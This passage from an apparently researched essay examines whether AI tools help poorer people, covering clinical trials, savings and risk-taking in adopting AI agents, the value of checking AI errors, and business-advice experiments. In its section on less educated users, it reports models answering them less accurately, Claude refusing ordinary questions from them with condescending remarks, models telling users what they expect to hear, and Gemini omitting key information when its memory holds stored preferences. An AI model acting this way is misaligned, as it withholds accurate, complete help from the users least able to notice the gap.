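A randomised trial in the same network then tested whether patients did better with AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment reversed the result,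 probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The trial rules out a large benefit over two weeks, but not a small one.

The tool cost 4 cents per patient, less than the 15 cents it saved on antibiotics. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red warnings judged 92 percent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But a stronger model would not by itself get officers to follow good advice. They followed the tool's advice in full only a fifth of the time and ignored it almost a quarter of the time, and the experts considered their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 72 percent of cases.

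Two weeks is also a short time to detect some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A few such cases could matter a great deal to the families but hardly change a 2 percent failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

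*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, raises doubts about the earlier finding of fewer errors. Community health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A doctor then examined the same patient independently and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The health workers liked the comments and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results.

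So AI can improve the notes without improving the care, and physicians who see only the notes may not be able to tell. This weakens the evidence from Korom and colleagues, whose reviewers also worked from records. It also weakens the argument that AI is safe because a human checks everything. The Nigerian health workers accepted about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones. Doctors like Akido's should be better at judging recommendations, but they usually have not met the patient.

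Written tests give much more favourable results. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and had experts grade a sample of the answers. All five models scored higher than local doctors and nurses. Google's Gemini 2 outscored the doctors by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale, and the models remained ahead when they worked in Kinyarwanda, the local language. A doctor's answer cost $5.43 and a model's less than half a cent. The graders seem to have preferred the models' longer answers, and no patients took part. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers in Rwanda* describes a field trial in which health workers use a model during real visits.

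*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 58 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. Those with access to a model scored 71.4 percent on written cases, and those without it scored 42.6 percent. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had earlier run a similar trial with 50 US doctors, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. The median scores in that trial were 76 percent with AI and 74 percent without, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The best-alternative argument predicts this pattern, with a large gain where unaided performance is low and almost none where it is high. But the Pakistani doctors' training may explain as much of the difference between the trials as their lower starting point does.

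Together, these studies support the second-class objection more than the written tests alone do. AI support looks cheap and reasonably safe, but nobody has yet shown that it makes patients in poor settings clearly healthier. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which adding a doctor to a Nigerian public clinic significantly improved both the quality of care and patients' outcomes. A patient in Kano can't hire that doctor, so AI may still be the best help available to them. But a government or donor often could, so the fair comparison for them is between the software and the doctor. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and current models are much stronger, so new trials might find larger benefits.

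### Asking a chatbot alone

Akido and the African clinics all put a trained worker between the model and the patient. Someone who asks a chatbot at home has no such help. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, notes that models diagnose well in simulations when they receive an organised summary of the case. Clinicians learn to write these summaries, while patients describe their symptoms in whatever order they occur to them.

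*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a randomised test in which 1,298 people read ten medical scenarios and had to say what was wrong and what to do about it, with help either from one of three chatbots or from a source of their own choice. The chatbots could identify most of the conditions when the researchers tested them alone, but people who used them did no better than people who chose their own source.

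That result counts against the rival claim because most people in the study's comparison group had access to free web searches. A person with no doctor can still use a search engine, so a chatbot helps only if it works better than that. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, particularly if they ask about symptoms the user has left out. User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether they do. In KFF's March poll, 92 percent of people who had asked AI about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, and the Nigerian health workers were also pleased with comments that did little for their patients.

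The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that many US doctors oppose a larger role for chatbots in medicine and warn that it will lead to misdiagnoses. Their warning matters most for patients who would otherwise see a doctor. For patients who would not, much depends on which tools they can get. In *I Hope You Are Doing Well*, Amirfar (2026), an administrator at a Brooklyn hospital that serves mostly disadvantaged patients, expects such hospitals to get good AI last, as they did with electronic records. Insurers that use AI to deny claims may have better tools than the hospitals that contest the denials. Poor patients could therefore start using free chatbots at home early but wait longer to benefit from the stronger systems that hospitals buy. Amirfar proposes a rule that any AI diagnostic tool an insurer approves for privately insured patients must also be available to people on Medicaid.

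## Why savings make people readier to try a technology that can fail

Asking a chatbot about a rash costs nothing, but an AI agent that renegotiates a mortgage or hires a builder could lose its user thousands of dollars. A household with no savings has good reason to refuse such help, even if the agent usually does well. If many households reason this way, savings affect who adopts the technology as well as who recovers from its mistakes.

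*Diffusion of Innovations* (2003), by the sociologist Everett Rogers, is the standard work on how new technologies spread. In the first edition, in 1962, Rogers wrote that early adopters have "a more favorable financial position than later adopters". *Stratification and Risk-Taking* (Cancian, 1967) quotes this line before questioning the usual explanation. People who try things first will sometimes pick a technology that fails, and *Reading*, a Lumen Learning text on the theory, notes that they typically need enough money to absorb those failures. But richer people might also adopt early because they can afford the price or hear about new products sooner. The best evidence on which reason matters comes from farming, where researchers have tried to separate fear of loss from lack of cash.

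### A gamble that suits only some households

A dollar matters more to someone with little money. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which measures changes in wealth by proportion. Going from $5,000 to $10,000 is worth as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000, and losing half of one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps. Losing nearly everything therefore hurts far more than losing the same number of dollars from a much larger fortune.

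Suppose an AI agent offers to renegotiate a household's loans. With probability 0.95 it gains the household $500, and with probability 0.05 it makes a mistake that costs $5,000. The average gain is 0.95 × $500 − 0.05 × $5,000 = $225. For a household with wealth W, the change in expected log wealth is

0.95 × ln((W + 500) / W) + 0.05 × ln((W − 5,000) / W)

The household should accept if this is positive. The last column of the table shows the highest probability of failure each household would accept.

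| Wealth | Change in expected log wealth | Equivalent to a certain | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | +0.002 | gain of $218 | 8.9% |
| $6,700 | about 0 | no change | 5.0% |
| $6,000 | −0.014 | loss of $81 | 4.3% |

The household with $100,000 values the agent at almost its full average gain. The household with $6,000 declines the agent because a failure would leave it with only $1,000. The threshold for accepting the agent is near $6,700.

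The last column also shows how a smaller buffer could delay adoption. If the failure rate started above 9 percent and halved every year, the household with $6,000 would start using the agent about a year after the one with $100,000.

These numbers depend on how strongly people are assumed to avoid risk, which economists measure with a coefficient that is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a coefficient of 2, the threshold rises to about $11,100. The formula also implies that a household with $5,000 or less should refuse at any failure rate, because a failure would leave it with nothing. In practice, bankruptcy law or relatives may limit the loss, and someone who owns nothing a creditor could take might accept more risk than the formula implies.

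The relevant measure of wealth is closer to the money a household can get hold of when a loss arrives than to the value of everything it owns. A worker with $6,000 in the bank, a secure salary and a credit card can spread a $5,000 loss over several years. A pensioner whose money is all in a house may not be able to sell it in time to pay a bill.

Many US households could not raise much money. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2024* (2025) reports that 63 percent of adults would cover an unexpected $400 bill with cash, savings or a credit card paid off at the next statement. Most of the others would borrow or sell something, and some could not pay at all. About 55 percent had set aside enough for three months' expenses. For most households that is more than $5,000, so perhaps half of adults could cover the loss in the example from savings.

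### Fertiliser in Ethiopia

Like the imaginary agent, fertiliser usually pays off but sometimes loses money. Farmers have to buy it before they know whether the rains will come. In *Consumption risk, technology adoption and poverty traps*, Dercon and Christiaensen (2007) studied how this risk affected 1,477 households in 15 rural Ethiopian communities, using four rounds of surveys between 1994 and 1999. Only 22 percent of the households used fertiliser in every round, and many switched between using it and not using it.

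Dercon and Christiaensen estimate that in a year of median rainfall, fertiliser raised cereal yields by about 24 percent. After paying for it, at average prices for the period, a farmer earned about 9 percent more per hectare. In a year as dry as the driest tenth of years, fertiliser added almost nothing to the harvest, and the farmer earned 544 birr per hectare instead of 793. Most buyers used seasonal loans, which lenders enforced harshly. In another survey they cite, a fifth of farmers had not fully repaid their fertiliser loans, mostly because the harvest had failed. These farmers faced penalties such as prison or had to sell livestock or food.

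In Dercon and Christiaensen's model, a household may avoid fertiliser for two reasons. It may lack the money or credit to buy a bag at planting time, or it may fear going hungry if the harvest fails. They express the fear of hunger by splitting the expected benefit of a little more fertiliser into two terms:

E[v′(c) × r] = E[v′(c)] × E[r] + Cov(v′(c), r)

Here r is the extra income from the fertiliser after its cost, and v′(c) is the value to the household of a little more consumption. Since fertiliser pays on average, the term E[v′(c)] × E[r] is positive. The covariance is negative for a household that cannot protect its consumption, because fertiliser loses money in dry years, when food is short and an extra birr is worth most. A household that can sell a cow or borrow to keep eating normally has a covariance near zero and can choose as if it did not mind risk. Two farmers with the same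 attitude to risk may therefore make different choices because only one of them owns cattle.

Testing this is difficult because a household's consumption after the harvest depends partly on whether it used fertiliser. Dercon and Christiaensen avoided this problem by using rainfall records. They first estimated that a 10 percent drop in rainfall reduced consumption by 2 percent for a household with the typical amount of livestock for its village, and by 1.5 percent for one with 2.7 times as much. They then used about 20 years of data from the nearest weather station to predict what each household would consume if the rains were as poor as in the worst fifth of years. Finally, they compared that prediction with the household's fertiliser use, controlling for the household's permanent characteristics and for anything that affected its whole village in a given year, such as prices.

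Households that expected to consume more in a bad year used more fertiliser, but the effect was modest. Those with 10 percent higher expected consumption used roughly 1.6 percent more fertiliser per hectare. Doubling expected bad-year consumption raised the odds of using any fertiliser by about 18 percent, whereas an extra adult man in the household raised them by about 42 percent. When Dercon and Christiaensen did not adjust for permanent differences between households, the effect on the amount of fertiliser appeared more than twice as large. A simple comparison of rich and poor AI users could exaggerate the importance of savings in the same way.

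The amount of livestock a household owned when it bought fertiliser had no clear effect of its own. Dercon and Christiaensen take this as evidence that fear of a bad year matters separately from lack of cash. Their test doesn't fully separate the two, because they also used livestock and actual consumption to predict how a household would manage in a bad year. But the result held when they added the household's previous consumption to the analysis, so their measure is less likely to just reflect which households were already better off.

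Other research suggests that avoiding risk can be expensive for the poor. Dercon and Christiaensen cite a study of semi-arid India in which a moderate reduction in weather risk would have raised the profits of the poorest fifth of farmers by up to 35 percent. In a dry district of Tanzania, farmers with few ways to cope with a bad year gave up as much as 20 percent of their income by growing safer crops such as sweet potatoes. In the 2011 journal version of their paper, Dercon and Christiaensen conclude that a lack of insurance or other ways to keep consumption steady traps some households in safe but poorly paid farming.

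### Cash or insurance in Ghana

A randomised experiment in northern Ghana tested the two reasons separately. In *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints* (2014), Karlan, Osei and colleagues divided 502 households that grew maize into four groups. One received cash, one free rainfall insurance, one both and one neither. The cash grants averaged $420. The insurance paid up to about $145 per acre if a local rain gauge recorded too many dry or wet days, whatever happened to the farmer's own crop.

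These farmers had little to fall back on. In the control group, the median household owned livestock worth about $450 and had no formal savings, while a drought could destroy a harvest worth about $950.

The two explanations predict different results. If farmers hold back because they lack cash, a grant should raise their spending on the farm, while insurance should slightly reduce it because insured farmers can consume more now and put less aside for later. If farmers hold back because they fear a loss, insurance should raise their spending even though it gives them no money at planting time.

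Insurance had a larger effect than cash. The experiment ran for two seasons, and the second included more farmers and offered the insurance for sale at random prices. Over both seasons, insured farmers spent $266 more on their farms than the control group's average of $2,058, an increase of 13 percent. Cash alone raised spending by only $2. Insured farmers also cultivated about one extra acre, compared with an average of six. They had to decide how much land to prepare before the insurance could pay out, so payouts cannot explain the extra acre, and the protection itself seems to have led them to cultivate more.

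The estimated $2 effect of cash has a margin of error running from a fall of about $290 to a rise of about $290, so the true effect could be substantial. Cash did raise spending on fertiliser and other chemicals by $56. But Karlan and colleagues show that many farmers could find money for their farms once they had insurance, which would be surprising if lack of cash were the main obstacle.

The farmers who received cash seem to have saved much of it. After the harvest they held about $606 more in livestock and grain than the control group, but they did not clearly take more risk despite this larger buffer. Insurance is cheaper protection because it pays only in bad years. Cover worth about $235 on five acres could pay as much as $725 in a drought, while $235 in savings would provide only $235. A household may therefore need a lot of savings before it takes as much risk as an insured one.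 The evidence that insurance encourages risk-taking is stronger than the evidence for the small sums a poor family could realistically save.

Taking more risk did not clearly make the farmers richer. The value of the harvest rose by less than farm spending in every group, although this calculation depends heavily on how Karlan and colleagues priced unpaid family labour. But the share of insured households that had missed meals because they could not afford food was 8 percentage points lower than the control group's 23 percent. Farmers became keener to buy insurance after they or people they knew had received a payout, and less keen after an insured season without one. A guarantee against losses from AI would probably also depend on people trusting it to pay out.

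Public safety nets may have a similar effect. Alem and Broussard (2016), in *The Impact of Safety Nets on Technology Adoption*, studied Ethiopian households after the government expanded food aid in response to a drought in 2002. Those who received food in exchange for work became more likely to use fertiliser, but free food had no clear effect. Among participants, households with more livestock increased their use most, which suggests that a safety net may help people with some assets more than those with none. The government did not assign the aid at random, so this is weaker evidence than the Ghana experiment.

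Alem and Broussard also cite a contrary result from Malawi, where farmers were less willing to borrow for improved seed when the loan came with insurance. Borrowers who can default on a loan already have some protection, and may see little reason to pay for more.

### Do the moderately rich hold back?

Cancian, an anthropologist, argued that wealth should make people more cautious, because a richer farmer has more to lose and less to gain from a gamble. But wealth also helps people pay for new methods and learn about them, which works against that caution. Cancian expected the very rich to be bold because they can afford losses or need to stay ahead, and the very poor to be timid because one failure could ruin them. The upper middle group would be unusually cautious, possibly more so than the group below it. This pattern should apply mainly while a technology is new, because adopting it becomes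 less risky as people learn how it works.

To test this, Cancian collected seven studies covering 1,624 farmers. The innovations ranged from hybrid maize seed in Iowa to selling maize at new government buying centres in Mexico. Cancian split each sample into rough quarters by wealth and calculated how likely farmers in each quarter were to be among the earliest adopters. The table gives these rates, scaled so that each row adds up to about 100. If wealth made no difference, every entry would be 25.

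| Location and number of farmers | Poorest quarter | Lower middle | Upper middle | Richest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico (93) | 17 | 21 | 16 | 46 |
| North Carolina (423) | 14 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Wisconsin (173) | 16 | 22 | 19 | 43 |
| Iowa (251) | 13 | 23 | 27 | 36 |
| Japan (91) | 18 | 27 | 23 | 33 |
| Kentucky (252) | 23 | 13 | 24 | 40 |
| North Carolina (341) | 10 | 11 | 25 | 54 |
| Average | 16 | 21 | 23 | 40 |

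The lower middle group was ahead of the upper middle in four of the seven studies, but chance alone would produce at least four about half the time. On average, the upper middle group was slightly ahead. Cancian's strongest result is that in all seven studies the upper middle group fell below a straight line drawn from the lower middle to the richest. This may reflect how far ahead the richest farmers were more than any special caution among those just below them. Cancian called the data "both scanty and inconclusive".

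Later research gave the theory little support. Gartrell and Gartrell (1985), in *Social status and agricultural innovation*, tested it on 34 studies and found only very weak signs of the predicted curve. They found much stronger evidence for a simpler pattern, that adoption rises steadily with status, although its strength varied a lot between studies. A follow-up by Gartrell, Gartrell and Lewis (1989) covered 34 rural surveys and found that the overall difference was the opposite of what Cancian predicted.

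A 2014 paper by Hu and Van den Bulte, described in Knowledge at Wharton, found that people of middling status are the quickest to adopt products that enhance their status. People at the top have less to gain from such products. This pattern concerns what people hope to gain, so it has little bearing on whether savings help them cope with losses.

The disagreement over the middle also matters less for the argument about AI than it may seem, because the richest quarter adopted earlier than the poorest in all of Cancian's studies. Cancian's explanation for the poorest group is that one failed experiment could ruin them, which is close to the explanation in the log-utility example.

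### Costly tasks and free questions

Savings matter only when a failure would be large compared with what a household has. If the agent in the example handled a task one hundredth the size, gaining $5 or losing $50, the threshold would fall from about $6,700 to about $67, and almost anyone could take the risk. Fear of loss therefore can't explain much of the income gap in everyday chatbot use. That gap probably has more to do with work, education and awareness.

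Savings should matter more when people let AI agents spend money, sign contracts or file documents. The surveys described earlier cannot test this because they recorded income rather than savings and mostly asked whether people used AI at all. A better survey would ask people with similar incomes but different savings which tasks they would hand over to an agent.

Households with little savings could also start with smaller tasks. If the household with $6,000 could give the agent half the job, gaining $250 or losing $2,500, it should accept. Its average gain would be $112.50, half what the richer household gets from the whole job, though a survey might count both households as adopters. A spending limit on the agent would have much the same effect.

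Some uses of AI reduce risk. Karlan and colleagues distinguish investments that do well in good years from hedges, which do well in bad ones, and expect people with better protection to hedge less. In Ghana, 26 percent of the control group had income from work off the farm, and the share was 6 percentage points lower among insured farmers who had received no cash. A chatbot can be a hedge for someone already in trouble, like the cleaner with the eviction notice. People with the smallest buffers should then want the tool most, which fits the rival claim.

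This assumes people have a reasonable idea of the risk. Ethiopian farmers knew what a drought could do, but someone using an AI agent for the first time may have no idea how often it fails. If the household with $6,000 believes the agent fails once in a hundred times, it should accept. If the true rate is five in a hundred and the household doesn't pay anyone to check the agent's work, it has taken a gamble it would have refused had it known. In that case, its lack of savings would not delay adoption but would make a failure much harder to survive.

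## What it takes to notice and repair an AI mistake

The household with $6,000 should turn down the agent that offers to renegotiate its loans. More savings would change that, and so would a reliable way to catch the agent's mistakes. If an accountant could check the new loan terms for $100 before the household signed them, it should accept the offer.

### What a check is worth

The average value of using an AI tool for one task is

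V = B − c − p[d r + (1 − d)L]

where

- B is the benefit if the tool gets the task right
- c is the cost of checking its work
- p is the probability that it makes an error
- d is the chance that the check catches the error
- r is the cost of repairing an error that the check catches
- L is the loss from an error that nobody catches, including the benefit the user expected.

In the loan example B is $500, p is 0.05 and L is $5,500, which is the $5,000 loss plus the $500 the household hoped to gain. Without a check, c and d are zero and V is 500 − 0.05 × 5,500 = $225. Suppose the accountant catches 80 percent of errors early enough to fix them for nothing. Then

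V = 500 − 100 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 5,500 = $345

The chance of a missed error falls from one in 20 to one in 100. The household's expected change in log wealth becomes

0.99 × ln(6,400 / 6,000) + 0.01 × ln(900 / 6,000) ≈ +0.045

This is positive, so the household should use the agent. The table compares this check with some alternatives. For each option, the last two columns show the certain gain or loss that each household would consider equally good, assuming the same logarithmic utility as before.

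| Check | Average gain | Household with $6,000 | Household with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $225 | −$81 | $218 |
| $100, catches 80% of errors | $345 | $276 | $343 |
| Free, catches 80% of errors | $445 | $379 | $443 |
| $100, catches 30% of errors | $208 | −$25 | $202 |

The richer household would use the agent even without the accountant, whose help raises the agent's value by about $125. The poorer household would refuse the agent without the accountant, but with the accountant's help it would use the agent and gain the equivalent of $276. Two households with the same $6,000 could therefore make different choices because someone in one household has a sister who is an accountant. Unequal access to checking can determine who adopts the technology, as well as who suffers from its mistakes.

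The poorer household should be willing to pay up to about $360 for this check, so the fee is not the obstacle. But it would need to know that the agent fails one time in 20 and find someone who can spot the failures. With a $100 check, the household should accept the agent only if the check catches at least 34 percent of the agent's errors.

The formula implies that a check pays for itself on average when c is less than p × d × (L − r), which is $220 in the example. For a task one hundredth the size, the limit would be $2.20, so hardly anyone should pay a professional to check a chatbot's advice about a phone bill. For a loan ten times as large, it would be $2,200, while the accountant's fee might be only slightly higher. Richer households tend to have more money at stake in each task, so they get more protection for each dollar they spend on checking.

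The formula does not include false alarms. If the accountant also rejected one in ten good deals, the household would lose another $47.50 on average, nearly as much as the $55 it loses through missed errors. Someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones makes both kinds of mistake. The Nigerian health workers described earlier, who were only slightly better than chance at picking out useful recommendations, must have rejected some good advice along with the bad.

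### Expertise, time and outside help

Expertise raises d because an expert knows roughly what a right answer should look like, and it lowers c because an expert can check faster. *The AI-Driven Skill Premium* (Hidalgo-Pérez, 2026) builds a theoretical model around this second effect. In the model, the cost of supervising AI falls as a worker's expertise rises, and it is higher in fields where errors are subtle, such as law. The cost also rises as AI becomes more capable, because more sophisticated output takes deeper knowledge to check.

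The model measures expertise on a scale where a senior worker scores 0.70 and a junior one 0.15. Once the technology is mature, AI makes the senior worker more productive. At a score of about 0.54, supervising the AI cancels out the benefit, and below that AI makes workers less productive. Hidalgo-Pérez chose this threshold to match an experiment with consultants, so it is an assumption of the model, not a result. Workers who noticed that the tool was slowing them down could stop using it, unless their employer insisted. The large losses in the model therefore apply mainly to people who don't notice or have no choice.

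In the model, savings affect how much time workers can spend learning. Hidalgo-Pérez assumes a maximum of 8 percent of their time for workers with little money or job security, and 50 percent for those with more. The exact figures are guesses, but a person with two jobs clearly has less time to get good at checking AI output.

More time does not help much if people don't know what to look for. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked students at Texas A&M University to teach themselves how language models work over three days, some using only the free version of ChatGPT, and then gave them an exam. Novices who studied with ChatGPT for three hours a day scored 38 percent, and those who had to study for four hours a day scored 37 percent. Novices who received a roadmap of the main concepts in a suggested order scored 45 percent, though the groups were small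 and the difference could be due to chance. The exam tested learning rather than error detection, but a checklist of what a loan contract should contain might similarly help a household notice an AI's mistakes, at almost no cost.

A second AI tool is the cheapest form of outside help. For someone who compares two chatbots, d is roughly the share of the first one's mistakes that the second does not repeat. That share could be well below 100 percent, because companies train their models on much of the same text. When the two chatbots disagree, the user learns that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

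Free second opinions may also be least reliable where people most need them. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tested a range of models on course assignments. The models were nearly always right on programming questions, whatever the difficulty. They also did well on easy game theory questions, but the earlier models made more mistakes on medium and hard ones. Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes but still made some.

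A professional on call can both raise d and lower r, because the person who finds the error usually knows how to fix it. The benefit depends heavily on when the error is found. Suppose the accountant finds the same 80 percent of errors only after the household has signed, when undoing each one costs $3,000. The average gain then falls from $345 to $225, the same as with no check. An invented case in a legal document is also easier to fix before filing, when a lawyer can simply delete it. A household that can phone an adviser the same day is therefore much better protected than one that waits three weeks for a free clinic, even if both advisers are equally good.

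### Whether less educated users get worse answers

The examples so far assume that p is the same for everyone. If AI tools made more errors when answering less educated people, the people least able to spot mistakes would also receive the most of them.

Some older models were less accurate in tests when the user appeared to have little education. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3 on about 1,800 multiple-choice questions. A short biography before each question described the supposed user, with varying education, English ability and country. On questions designed to expose common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users than when they had no biography. On school science questions, only Claude was clearly worse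 for less educated users in general. Accuracy fell most for less educated users who were not native English speakers.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when it was given no user biography. Some refusals were condescending. In one, Claude declined because the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", though it answered the same question correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest this may happen because people who rate answers during training reward those that confirm what they already believe, which teaches models to tell less knowledgeable users what they expect to hear.

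Few people give a chatbot their biography, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies they used, most of them written by a language model, were caricatures. But *Who's Asking?* (2025) found a similar pattern in factual questions. Users presented as having a basic reading level got less accurate answers than those presented as advanced readers, particularly from Anthropic's Sonnet models, which sometimes gave simpler material instead of a correct answer.

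*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested newer models and found a more reassuring result. Many chatbots now store facts about their users between conversations, so a user's background can affect an answer without the user mentioning it. The researchers added a line to this memory saying, for instance, that the user had left school at 15 or had a low income, then counted how often answers left out information that mattered to the user's decision. They had predicted that such a line would raise the omission rate by at least 10 percentage points in Gemini and DeepSeek. For people who left school at 15 and people on low incomes, the increase was 5 points or less in every model and could have been zero. The largest effect was 8 points, in Gemini, for people who spoke English as a second language.

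Stored preferences did much more damage. Gemini left out key information in 16 percent of answers when its memory was empty and in 64 percent when it held a preference, such as brevity. A parent who once asked for short answers could miss an important warning months later and have no reason to suspect it. Anyone could overlook the omission, but someone who already knows the subject is more likely to notice it.

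These studies measured different things in different models, so they don't prove that the problem has gone away, but they suggest that the prompt itself now matters more than who wrote it. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), prompts with better content, organisation and vocabulary received better-written replies, but correct grammar and spelling made no such difference. The study rated how well the replies were written, not how accurate they were. Still, people with more education have had more practice at writing a clear account of the facts, which a chatbot needs to give a good answer.

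### Business advice in Kenya

In a field experiment, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured something close to V, using people's earnings. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The owners' businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés, and monthly profits mostly ranged from about $15 to $340. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

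Half of the owners, chosen at random, received free, unlimited use of a WhatsApp assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The assistant answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received a standard business guide, which earlier research suggested few of them would read. The researchers recorded everyone's revenue and profits in three surveys beforehand and four over the following two months. Ninety-seven percent of the owners completed all four later surveys.

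On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. The researchers had decided in advance to compare owners whose businesses were performing above and below the median at the start. In the version later published in *Management Science* as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant lowered the weaker group's performance by nearly 10 percent and may have raised the stronger group's by over 15 percent. The loss is more certain than the gain. In the 2024 draft, the margin of error for the weaker group excludes zero, while for the stronger group it runs from a slight loss to a gain about twice the estimate.

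These owners would have earned more without AI, whereas most arguments about AI and inequality assume that poorer people only gain less from it. They were by definition the owners whose businesses made less money, so this experiment is more relevant to income than the many that divide people by skill.

In their 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues proposed that the reason was that weaker performers asked about harder problems. One of them asked what to do about a competitor who kept undercutting the shop's prices, while a typical question from a thriving business was how to invest 20,000 shillings in a new location. The evidence for this explanation was weak, since such a difference would appear about one time in ten even if the two groups' questions were equally hard. In the published version, they conclude instead that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted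 on different parts of it.

Weaker performers tended to choose generic suggestions. About 51 percent of those with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising among their recent changes, compared with about 39 percent of those without it. Stronger performers were more likely to choose something that suited their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Discounts and advertising cost money straight away, and if they don't bring in enough extra customers, profits fall.

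In the formula's terms, p was high because many of the assistant's suggestions would not work for a particular business, and the owners differed in d. Money could also be part of the explanation. Otis and colleagues point out that many of the recommendations were expensive to carry out and that some problems take capital to solve. An owner without reserves may have to abandon an advertisement before it pays off. The experiment can't separate the effect of poor choices from the effect of a lack of reserves.

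GPT-4 is also more than three years old. A current model with access to a shop's accounts might not suggest discounts to an owner who can't afford them. The owner would still have to supply the accounts and notice when the model had misinterpreted them.

### Experiments in which weaker performers gained more

In most early experiments, less skilled workers gained most from AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones from 2023 to 2025. The call-centre study mentioned earlier, in which novices gained most, covered 5,172 workers, who solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average with AI. Among 444 professionals who did writing tasks, access to ChatGPT improved quality and saved time, and the weaker writers gained most. When 758 consultants used AI for tasks it could do well, the bottom half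 improved by about 43 percent and the top half by 17 percent.

Those experiments compared people who already had similar jobs, so they show little about people with very different levels of schooling. Cruces and colleagues tested that directly in late 2025 with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to read an attached report, work out what had gone wrong and reply with a solution. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

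Without AI, participants with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less. With AI, the difference was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller. Both groups improved with AI, the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.834. The more educated wrote somewhat more detailed prompts, which helps explain why the gap did not close completely.

The researchers then asked everyone, without AI, to explain the cause of the problem and recall some facts about it. Less educated participants who had used AI earlier did slightly better than those who had not, but a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between the education groups reappeared. AI had therefore improved what people could produce more than what they understood. This matters for correcting errors because a person has to understand an answer to defend it to a boss or a tax office after something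 goes wrong.

The Texas students who studied with ChatGPT scored 56 percent in the exam, compared with 48 percent for the others. Skill with AI, which Anand and Idan define as the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and refine them, predicted how much ChatGPT helped. Students' grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not clearly predict this. Novices who were skilled with AI gained the most, and novices without this skill gained much less.

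If that is right, the people who usually have an advantage may not have one here. But the study had only 179 participants, too few to rule out a moderate effect of grades. Twenty students dropped out of the group without AI and nine dropped out of the group with it, which could distort the comparison. The paper also describes skill with AI as self-rated in one place and as inferred from students' behaviour in another. If students rated themselves, the measure may partly reflect confidence.

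Skill with AI could also become tied to income, because people learn by using the tools and people with higher incomes use them more. Before the Argentine experiment began, 77 percent of the better educated participants and 68 percent of the less educated had used AI, a fairly small difference.

Anthropic's survey of Claude users, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), seems to show large gains at both ends of the pay scale. It describes a delivery driver who was using Claude to start an online shop and a landscaper who was building a music app. But the survey didn't ask users directly how much more productive they were. Claude read their free-form answers, guessed their occupations and rated their gains from 1 to 7, and 42 percent gave no clear indication either way. Users also can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. A landscaper can tell whether the app plays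 music but probably not whether it stores customers' passwords safely.

### Whether a novice can see the mistake

In the experiments where weaker performers gained most, participants could usually tell whether an answer was good, even if they could not have produced it themselves. A nervous writer can read a draft and see that it is clear. The Argentine participants had all the facts they needed in the attached report. By contrast, judging a suggestion about prices in a Nairobi shop takes knowledge of its customers, and the results arrive weeks later, mixed up with everything else that affects sales.

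| Experiment | Who gained more | How users could judge an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Novices | The customer's problem goes away or it doesn't |
| Professional writing | Weaker writers | By reading the draft |
| Business email, Argentina | Less educated adults | By comparing it with the attached report |
| Self-study, Texas | Students skilled with AI | With difficulty, since the subject was new to many |
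| Business advice, Kenya | Stronger businesses | By knowing the business, or waiting for sales figures |

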